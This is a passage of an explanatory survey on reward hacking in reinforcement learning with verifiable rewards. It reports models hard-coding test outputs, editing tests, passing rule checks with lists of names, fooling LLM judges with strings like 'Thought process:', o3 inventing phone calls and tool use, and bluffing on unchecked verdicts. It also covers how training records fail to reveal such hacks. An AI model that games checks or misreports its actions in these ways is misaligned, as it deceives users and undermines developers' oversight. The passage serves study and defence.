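Unit tests miss mistakes on any input they leave out, as in the leap-year example, and larger test suites have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 28.5 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adds that some verifiers run only the tests the policy can see, or treat a program's printed output as evidence that it works. A program could pass a check on printed output by printing the expected result without computing it.

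Checkers for mathematics can be too loose. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, so it would accept 12,346 in place of 12,345. Lean, a computer proof checker, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks found some formal statements that were vacuous and others that nobody could prove.

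Checks on the final answer also pass responses that reach the correct answer through lucky guesses or faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi count this as a verifier error only if the developer wanted valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

Verifiers also reject correct answers. A checker that compares text may mark "0.5" wrong because its answer key contains "1/2". In one audit, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the most common causes of wrongful rejection were differences in language, formatting or notation. When rule-based mathematics checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such checker had a wrongful-rejection rate of 10.4 per cent and accepted no wrong answers. A language model doing the same job had a wrongful-rejection rate of 16.2 per cent and a wrongful-acceptance rate of 33.6 per cent.

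### Delay, plateau or collapse

Random errors in either direction mostly slow training down. Suppose a verifier rejects 20 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, at random. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. GRPO compares each rollout with its group, so what matters is the difference:

1 − (share of correct answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

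Here the difference is 0.7, so training still favours correct answers, but more weakly. If the difference falls to zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it becomes negative, training favours wrong answers. Some models tolerate much of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which leaves a difference of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of the questions.

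Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake consistently on the same kind of response, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid such responses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect verifier and adding one type of error at a time.

| Error added to the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
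|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stalled below the level of clean training |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3 per cent |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6 per cent |

With a perfect verifier, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent. When the verifier rejected a common format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned the arithmetic as usual. Wrongful rejections can still lower accuracy somewhat in practice. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule-based checker's wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

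Accepted errors did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. The advantages were then close to zero, so the policy got little training signal to become more exact. Some accepted errors are worse than others because they encourage a habit that replaces the work the task requires, as the trigger words show. Most responses that started with "Certainly" still contained careful arithmetic. To use the word "python", however, the policy learned to skip the arithmetic and write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output.

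The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct number caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. A likely reason is that the correct number is still the safest target when wrong answers are accepted on both sides of it, but a model can get more reward by aiming to one side if only that side's errors are accepted.

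Accepting wrong answers does not always cause visible harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. One copy of each model was rewarded on those tests and the other on a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem. After 400 steps, the main model's copy trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy, but it scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems.

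Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs from those runs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48 per cent were truly wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code. So training did reward some wrong programs, but their share of the rewards did not grow, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Unlike the trigger word "python", which earns a reward on every problem, a wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually earns nothing on the next. Zhang makes no claim about longer runs or models above 1.5 billion parameters.

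### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when hacks, meaning wrong responses that the verifier accepts, come to dominate. In its model, the acceptance rate p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the hacked share q is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The model assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q).

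Suppose p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during training while q rises from 0.10 to 0.45:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses, p | 50% | 70% |
| Share of accepted responses that are wrong, q | 10% | 45% |
| Accepted errors, p × q | 5% | 31.5% |
| Correct responses, p × (1 − q) | 45% | 38.5% |

The average reward equals p, so it gains 20 points, and a developer watching it would see steady progress. Correctness falls by 6.5 points.

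A rising hacked share does not always reduce correctness, because a rising acceptance rate can make up for it. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls exactly when

p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the acceptance rate rises. For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, correctness falls when q rises more than about 1.2 times as fast as p.

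It may seem odd that q should rise at all, since the verifier pays the same for a hack as for a correct response. The explanation lies in how an update changes the model's weights. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that makes its group more likely fastest. If training follows the reward gradient exactly, the log odds of a hack among accepted responses, log(q / (1 − q)), change at the rate

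p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The last term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

The other term in the brackets is leakage from correctness to hacks. It is positive when the change in weights that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, a coding policy might learn to study the visible tests before writing code. That would help it write correct programs instead of failing ones, but it could help even more with hard-coding the expected results. Leakage can also be negative and work against the hack bias.

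Moya and colleagues illustrate the balance with a policy that has three responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance between the gradients is 2, so the brackets contain 2q − 1. Hacks gain on correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In the leap-year example, the hard-coded trick starts as a quarter of the passing programs, so a policy this simple would move away from it. If the trick had started as more than half of them, its share would have grown. The earlier calculation kept the ratio of hacks to correct responses fixed because it found the best policy under a KL penalty and did not follow training step by step.

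A real language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so its threshold can be much lower or higher than one half, and it changes during training. In simulations with another simple policy, correctness improved when hacks started as 10 per cent of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they started at 50 per cent.

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the task of replacing a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The set-up strongly favoured this result, because the prompt supplied the hack and the team had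 fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of hacks and correct responses before reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that hacks can almost entirely replace correct responses under these conditions, but not how often that happens in ordinary training.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run is not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward, weight and gradient.

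Suppose two developers run the same training with the same verifier and random choices, but the verifier accepts wrong responses for only one of them. It returns the same rewards in both cases, so the updates and the whole training record are identical. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise an alarm for both developers or for neither, and it will be wrong about one of them.

Knowing that hacks exist does not help identify them, because the record is consistent with any given accepted response being either correct or a hack. A method that relies on the record alone cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses, because an update that removes hacks under one account of what is correct removes correct responses under another. The same limit applies to methods that only restrain how the policy changes, as in the leap-year example, where the KL penalty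 treated the trick and the correct rule alike.

The proof assumes that whoever reads the record knows only what the verifier reports about correctness. Developers usually know more. For example, anyone familiar with the calendar can see that a program returning true only for 2000 and 2024 is wrong. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can rule out the alternatives the proof depends on. Their result shows that reward curves and similar data cannot provide a general guarantee, but it does not mean that every monitor fails. The other assumptions matter less. For instance, allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses would not make a guarantee possible.

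An audit adds the missing information by establishing whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks less likely. They then remove the part of that change that would alter the acceptance rate and apply what remains:

correction = −λ × (gradient of the probability of audited hacks, with its component along the reward gradient removed)

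λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at any given moment, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the audits cover every hack, hacks make up a falling share of accepted responses and correctness rises whenever the correction is stronger than the combined pressure from hack bias and leakage. Lowering the probability of a hack itself requires an even stronger correction.

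In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised correctness on test prompts to 97.2 per cent, and auditing only a random quarter of those responses gave 95.2 per cent. The run that ended at 2.2 per cent used the same verifier, task and starting model. The model could therefore learn the task, but ordinary training lacked information about which accepted responses were correct.

### Rules about trains

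In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models already released by companies gave wrong answers that a verifier accepted. Each task describes several trains and their cars, including details such as colour, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks that the rule gives the right labels for the listed trains.

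A model can pass without finding any rule by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. GPT-5 mini did this openly on one problem. On another, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule, writing in effect that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or one of several other individually named cars.

To expose the shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but left their colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The researchers counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the original check but failed the renamed one. In terms of the proof about training records, the test uses outside knowledge of the task, namely that names should not matter.

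They gave each model 1,000 tasks, of which 250 were in the hardest group:

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Shortcuts were more common on harder tasks and when models reasoned for longer. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Helff and colleagues report that shortcuts appeared only in models trained with RLVR. This suggests that RLVR may contribute to the behaviour, but OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained its models, so whether they used RLVR is presumed. RLVR is not sufficient to cause shortcuts, since OLMo-3 32B was trained with it and took none. OLMo-3.1,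 which had the same training for longer, took 13 across all the tasks.

A training experiment gives much better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier as its reward and the other with the check that renames the trains. In the copy trained with the simple verifier, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the renamed check. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so in this setting the model learned shortcuts because the simple verifier accepted wrong answers. The experiment covered one small model and one type of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues do not know whether larger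 models would do the same.

### Special cases in code

Coding agents trained with reinforcement learning have also interfered with tests or ended programs early to get a passing score without doing the work, according to Baker and colleagues (2025) and others cited by Helff and colleagues. Ending a program early can work if the checker counts any program that stops without an error as a success.

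Anthropic described a milder habit in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports the model's safety evaluations. The model sometimes passed coding tests by special-casing, which means returning the exact values needed to pass instead of writing a general solution. Less often, it changed the tests to match its code. It usually tried several general solutions first and turned to special cases when those failed, particularly if the tests contradicted one another or unusual inputs were hard to handle. It often disclosed the special cases in code comments.

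Anthropic attributes the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. This is consistent with group-based training, in which a special-cased program receives a large advantage if it is the only one in its group to pass. But the system card does not describe the tests used in training or report a comparison with a model trained on better tests.

The card also reports that user testing missed the special-casing, because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures. Automated classifiers detected it by reading the training transcripts. This is consistent with the proof about training records, because a classifier that recognises special-casing uses knowledge of what a proper solution looks like, which the test results do not contain. Anthropic made special-casing much less frequent before launch but did not eliminate it.

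### Judges that accept a colon

Rule-based checkers work poorly for answers that can be phrased in many ways, so developers often use a language model as the verifier. It receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judges whether the response matches the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a serious weakness in this method, discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

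The researchers then gave ten such strings to a range of judges. These are the rates at which some of them accepted two of the strings as correct answers to a mixed set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | A single colon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
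| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer. Specialised verifiers also failed. General-Verifier, for example, accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a great deal, which suggests that the problem is partly due to how the judge handles the question. Judges fine-tuned on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers accepted almost none of the strings.

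A policy that grades its own outputs can also raise its reward by grading more leniently. Dash and colleagues, who trusted verifiable rewards only when the checks were exact, trained a model to follow instructions using its own grades as the reward. Without safeguards, its measured reward rose while its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test with exact checks, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps.

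By late 2026, some judges had become much harder to fool with such strings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges with 14 kinds of empty answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released that year, accepted essentially only one kind. Among the older judges, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well they rejected empty ones. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9 against 93.3 per cent), but it accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original model. In the paper's training runs on hard problems, policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

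Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned these policies to produce the empty answers occasionally. Before that, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses were empty answers. In three control runs without the added empty answers, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps of training against the most vulnerable of the four main judges.

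## Odd behaviour that outcome rewards leave unchecked

Even a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer leaves most of a response ungraded, including the explanation and any claims about what the policy did. A rollout that reaches the right answer earns full reward even if it switches between languages or describes a website the policy never visited.

The ungraded text still changes during training, because each update makes every token of a successful rollout more likely. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, and one of the eight contains an odd word that doesn't affect the result. The word has a three in eight chance of being in a correct rollout, where its advantage is about +1.29, and a five in eight chance of being in a wrong one, where its advantage is about −0.77. The average is zero, so the reward doesn't favour the word. But training uses a limited number of rollouts, so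 a habit can become more common by chance, and the reward does nothing to reverse this. A habit that slightly improves accuracy will spread whether or not readers can understand it.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding a model only for its answers makes it rely on this reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

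To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token, forced the model to answer, and measured how far the probability of its eventual answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A model that is already 95 per cent sure of its answer after the first word scores close to zero. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

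The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan while accuracy improved. Both properties rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better, so the reasoning was probably never necessary there.

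Yu and colleagues then added rewards for the two properties. Both improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. Better reasoning therefore did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, and the original reward had not produced it because that reward did not apply to the reasoning.

### Mixed languages and unfamiliar words

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the right markers. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The KL penalty did little to hold the policy near its starting point, because its coefficient was a low 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the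 reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reduced performance slightly. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, or the extra reward may have competed with the main one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case in which an accuracy-only reward drove a small model's language consistency to zero. A consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy, so the mixing served no purpose in that case.

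Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's, counting reasoning and answer together. They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, whatever reasoning precedes it. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples does set a limit, because a model that stops writing like the examples fits them less well.

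Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof only weakly supports that conclusion, because under this definition a policy drifts if it is right more often than people, even if it writes in perfect English. If people solve a problem 80 per cent of the time, and a policy writes the same solutions in the same words but picks a correct one more often, its drift is 0.43 nats when it is right 99 per cent of the time, 1.34 nats at 99.99 per cent, and infinite at 100 per cent. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems too hard for people, a policy that kept to human-like reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, which changes what the reasoning means. But the policy could also write correct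 reasoning in ordinary words, as a mathematician does with a new proof.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five runs of RLVR and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer the policy had given. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, the RLVR solutions were harder to follow than the supervised fine-tuning ones, even at checkpoints of similar accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost no difference.

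Sullivan and Koller think drift appears when a task requires new behaviour. Before training, Qwen's first or last answer was correct on about 61 per cent of problems, but the model often went on to invent further questions, and the verifier graded the last answer. About two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started at 8 and 3 per cent by the same measure, so they had more to learn. This explanation fits the results but rests on one contrast between models that also differ in many ways. The comparison with fine-tuned models also favours fine-tuning, because those models were imitating readable solutions.

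GSM8K answers are numbers, so a verifier is unlikely to accept a wrong one. The result supports the prediction from Lambert's scheme that strange language can appear even when the verifier accepts no wrong answers. The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Policies trained by RLVR from the same model were worse at following one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned policies were, as one would expect if text that the reward ignores varies by chance.

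The drift in these small models was mild. One model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 is much stranger, with phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Researchers who tested OpenAI models for scheming found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in the models' reasoning as in ordinary web text. The word appeared more often on science questions than in the tests for scheming. METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" when it evaluated GPT-5.

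Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to make models' reasoning hard to read. Those who think it does point to R1-Zero and to o3 before its safety training, when some words in its reasoning had already acquired new meanings. They suspect that the reasoning of other companies' models stays readable because developers applied training pressure to it, on purpose or by accident.

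Sceptics reply that many models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, reason in something close to ordinary English, although some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They also find R1-Zero, which was not rewarded for readable language, much easier to read than o3. They further object that undisclosed pressure towards readable reasoning can explain away any readable model, so no finished model can count as evidence against the theory.

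o3's strange reasoning text seems to have more than one cause. The repetition of certain words seems to have come mostly from the later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on written reasoning, while the changes in meaning came earlier. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from reasoning considerably reduced performance. If so, some of the strange text improves performance, and reinforcement learning would have tended to preserve it. A reward based only on the final answer permits all of this, but it can't explain why o3 drifted so much further than other models trained on similar rewards. Training one large model with and without pressure on its reasoning would help settle the dispute.

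### Actions that o3 never took

The same model gave false accounts of its own actions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that o3 made up actions it said it had taken while working on tasks, and in one case claimed to have a laptop. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects similar reports from users. When one user asked where to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. When another asked for the source of a scholarship statistic, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations.

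Lambert suggests in Interconnects that OpenAI may have rewarded successful tool calls and that the verifier sometimes mistook a fake call for a real one. After a few such rewards, the model would keep making fake calls. He also suspects that OpenAI relied heavily on language models as judges, alongside exact checks for mathematics and code.

Suppose a real search finds the necessary information 60 per cent of the time, and a judge that reads only the final report accepts an invented search 80 per cent of the time. Inventing searches then earns more reward than running them. This would be another case of a verifier passing wrong answers. But false reports could also survive a perfect check of the answer, since a policy that can already produce the right answer loses no reward by inventing an account of how it found it. The small model that learned from simulated users' ratings to report failed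 bookings as successful shows that training can teach false reports of this kind, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's training did.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggests a different explanation, that o3 may be improvising as a base model does. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a document as its likely author would. A person given o3's task could truthfully say they had spent a weekend reading, which may be why o3 says so about something it read in 36 seconds. The commenter argues that this claim is too obviously false to fool anybody and wouldn't please the user even if it did. The explanation fits o3's claims about phone calls and a laptop less well, as the commenter partly concedes, because a user who believed them would trust the answer more. The weekend claim doesn't settle the question either, because a judge that rewarded signs of effort could have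 encouraged it during training, even if it does little to impress users.

A third possible source is deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about its written policies. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini often claimed to have completed tasks beyond its abilities, and they argue that deliberative alignment could have caused this.

No public training data shows which of these explanations is right. OpenAI could test Lambert's by searching its training logs for rewarded rollouts that report tool calls the system never recorded. As Lambert points out, the software that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action happened. If such rollouts were rare, his explanation would be doubtful. If invented actions were just as common before reinforcement learning, that would support the improvisation explanation.

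### When guessing pays

A reward based only on correct answers also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the policy's answer is right with probability p, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

If a wrong answer costs λ, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is better than abstaining only when

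p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and this threshold rises to 75 per cent with λ = 3.

o3's results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, show what is at stake. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 answered 59 per cent correctly and hallucinated on 33 per cent, compared with 47 and 16 per cent for the earlier o1. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 scores higher than o1 unless each wrong answer costs more than about 0.7. A reward without a penalty would therefore favour o3's behaviour. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, right and wrong, and said that finding the cause would need more research.

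In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predicted when training would teach a related kind of bluff, in which a model asserts something that the verifier can't check. Suppose a model must say whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so the model always receives the reward for that answer, even when it is bluffing about a program that has a bug.

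Let b be the payment for the unchecked verdict, r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that an attempt to demonstrate the bug succeeds. The bluff earns b and the honest attempt earns pr on average. If k of n rollouts in a group bluff and the rest make an honest attempt, the expected advantages are

bluff: ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)

honest attempt: (k / n) × (pr − b)

Training should therefore favour honesty when pr/b is greater than 1. With b = 1, r = 1.2 and p = 0.7, the ratio is 0.84 and bluffing spreads. Raising r to 1.6 gives 1.12, and honesty should win. (Bottman and Oblomkov left out the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

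Tests of the rule used two small coding models and puzzles in Datalog, a logic language, where the policy must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A proof shows that it does, and its absence from a complete list of everything that follows shows that it doesn't. The reward was deliberately designed to credit the answer "it follows" without a valid proof. Some Datalog models were trained further beforehand to raise p. A run counted as collapsed if the policy gave the honest verdict in at most 20 per cent of cases where bluffing was possible, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60 per cent.

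| Condition | p before training | Nearest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, with extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, with extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
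| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The roles are reversed in the last row. Adding λ to every reward turns the penalty scheme into one where "I don't know" always earns λ and a right answer earns 1 + λ, so collapse here means that the model falsely claims ignorance. The model was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered, which puts the predicted threshold at a penalty of about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but mostly stopped at about 9. A penalty meant to stop guessing can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly.

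Some runs survived slightly below the threshold because training also raises p. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The expected reward was the same at the start, but only the checker's rose as the policy improved. On the two-step puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four checker runs became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68 to 85 per cent honest, while every lottery run collapsed. On the three-step puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction in advance that each checker run had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving but would stay more honest than the lottery runs. None of the checker runs survived, but they ended at 20 to 47 per cent honest, compared with 0.2 per cent or less for the lottery runs.

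Just above the threshold, honesty often fell before it rose, because learning to call bug-free programs "correct" made the policy more likely to give that verdict for every program. Training one coding model only on buggy programs removed the early fall, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. Too large a reward for finding bugs had a similar but milder effect. After 100 steps at a ratio of 3, the two coding models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs, compared with 79 and 78 per cent at a ratio of 2.

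The models that collapsed on two-step puzzles still had the information they needed. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement logically follows. After the collapse, the same probe still ranked pairs of one statement that follows and one that doesn't correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, which supports calling the behaviour bluffing.

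These experiments vary the reward while holding the task and starting model fixed, so they give much better evidence of cause than the reports about o3. But they cover only models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the thresholds come from single runs. They were also designed to reward the bluff, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often o3's training rewarded it.

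### Random rewards that raise scores

Even the lottery could keep a policy honest when the ratio was above the threshold. The lottery run survived at a ratio of 1.07 on the two-step puzzles, although its attempts succeeded no more often than before training. A change in behaviour during reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that the policy learned it from what the verifier checked.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model already tended to reason by writing out computer code, and its answers were more accurate when it did. Training made this habit more common even when the rewards contained no information.

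Random rewards favour no particular behaviour on average, so any consistent change in the model's behaviour must come from the algorithm. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by a set proportion in one round, often 20 per cent. A token that starts at 1 per cent reaches that limit at 1.2 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent would reach it only at an impossible 108 per cent, so the rule never limits its rise. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

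Later in 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen models had also seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, correct rewards improved its performance but random ones did not. Random rewards may therefore draw out habits and memorised answers without teaching a new skill.

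Sullivan and Koller's results are a smaller example of the same problem, since most of Qwen's improvement on GSM8K came from learning to stop after answering. Many of the experiments on reward gaming also use Qwen models. Before attributing a new habit to a particular reward, researchers should check that it doesn't appear under random rewards and does appear in a model from another family.

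## Why a loophole is exploited in one training run and not in another

A loophole has no effect on training until a rollout uses it, however flawed the grader is. Whether a run ends in gaming therefore depends on how often rollouts find the loophole by chance and on what else earns reward at the time.

### From one rollout in a thousand

Suppose the starting model produces a trick once in 1,000 rollouts, and each prompt gets a group of 16. The probability that a group contains the trick is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. A batch of 1,000 prompts would still contain about 16 such groups, and the number climbs quickly as the trick spreads:

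| Share of rollouts that use the trick | Groups containing it, per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 2 |
| 0.1% | 16 |
| 1% | 149 |
| 10% | 815 |

A rollout that uses the trick has an advantage of about +3.9 if it is the only one in its group to pass, but only +1 if half the group passes. Either way, the update makes the trick's tokens more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the trick can also become more likely on prompts where it has not yet appeared. The next batch then contains more examples of the trick to reinforce.

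Suppose each update multiplies the odds that a rollout uses the trick by 1.25. The trick would go from one in 1,000 rollouts to half of them in 31 updates, and starting from one in 10,000 would add only about ten more. Real growth is slower at first, because few rollouts in each update contain a rare trick. A trick that occurs once in a million rollouts would appear in only about one batch in 63, so most of the delay would come from waiting for it to first appear.

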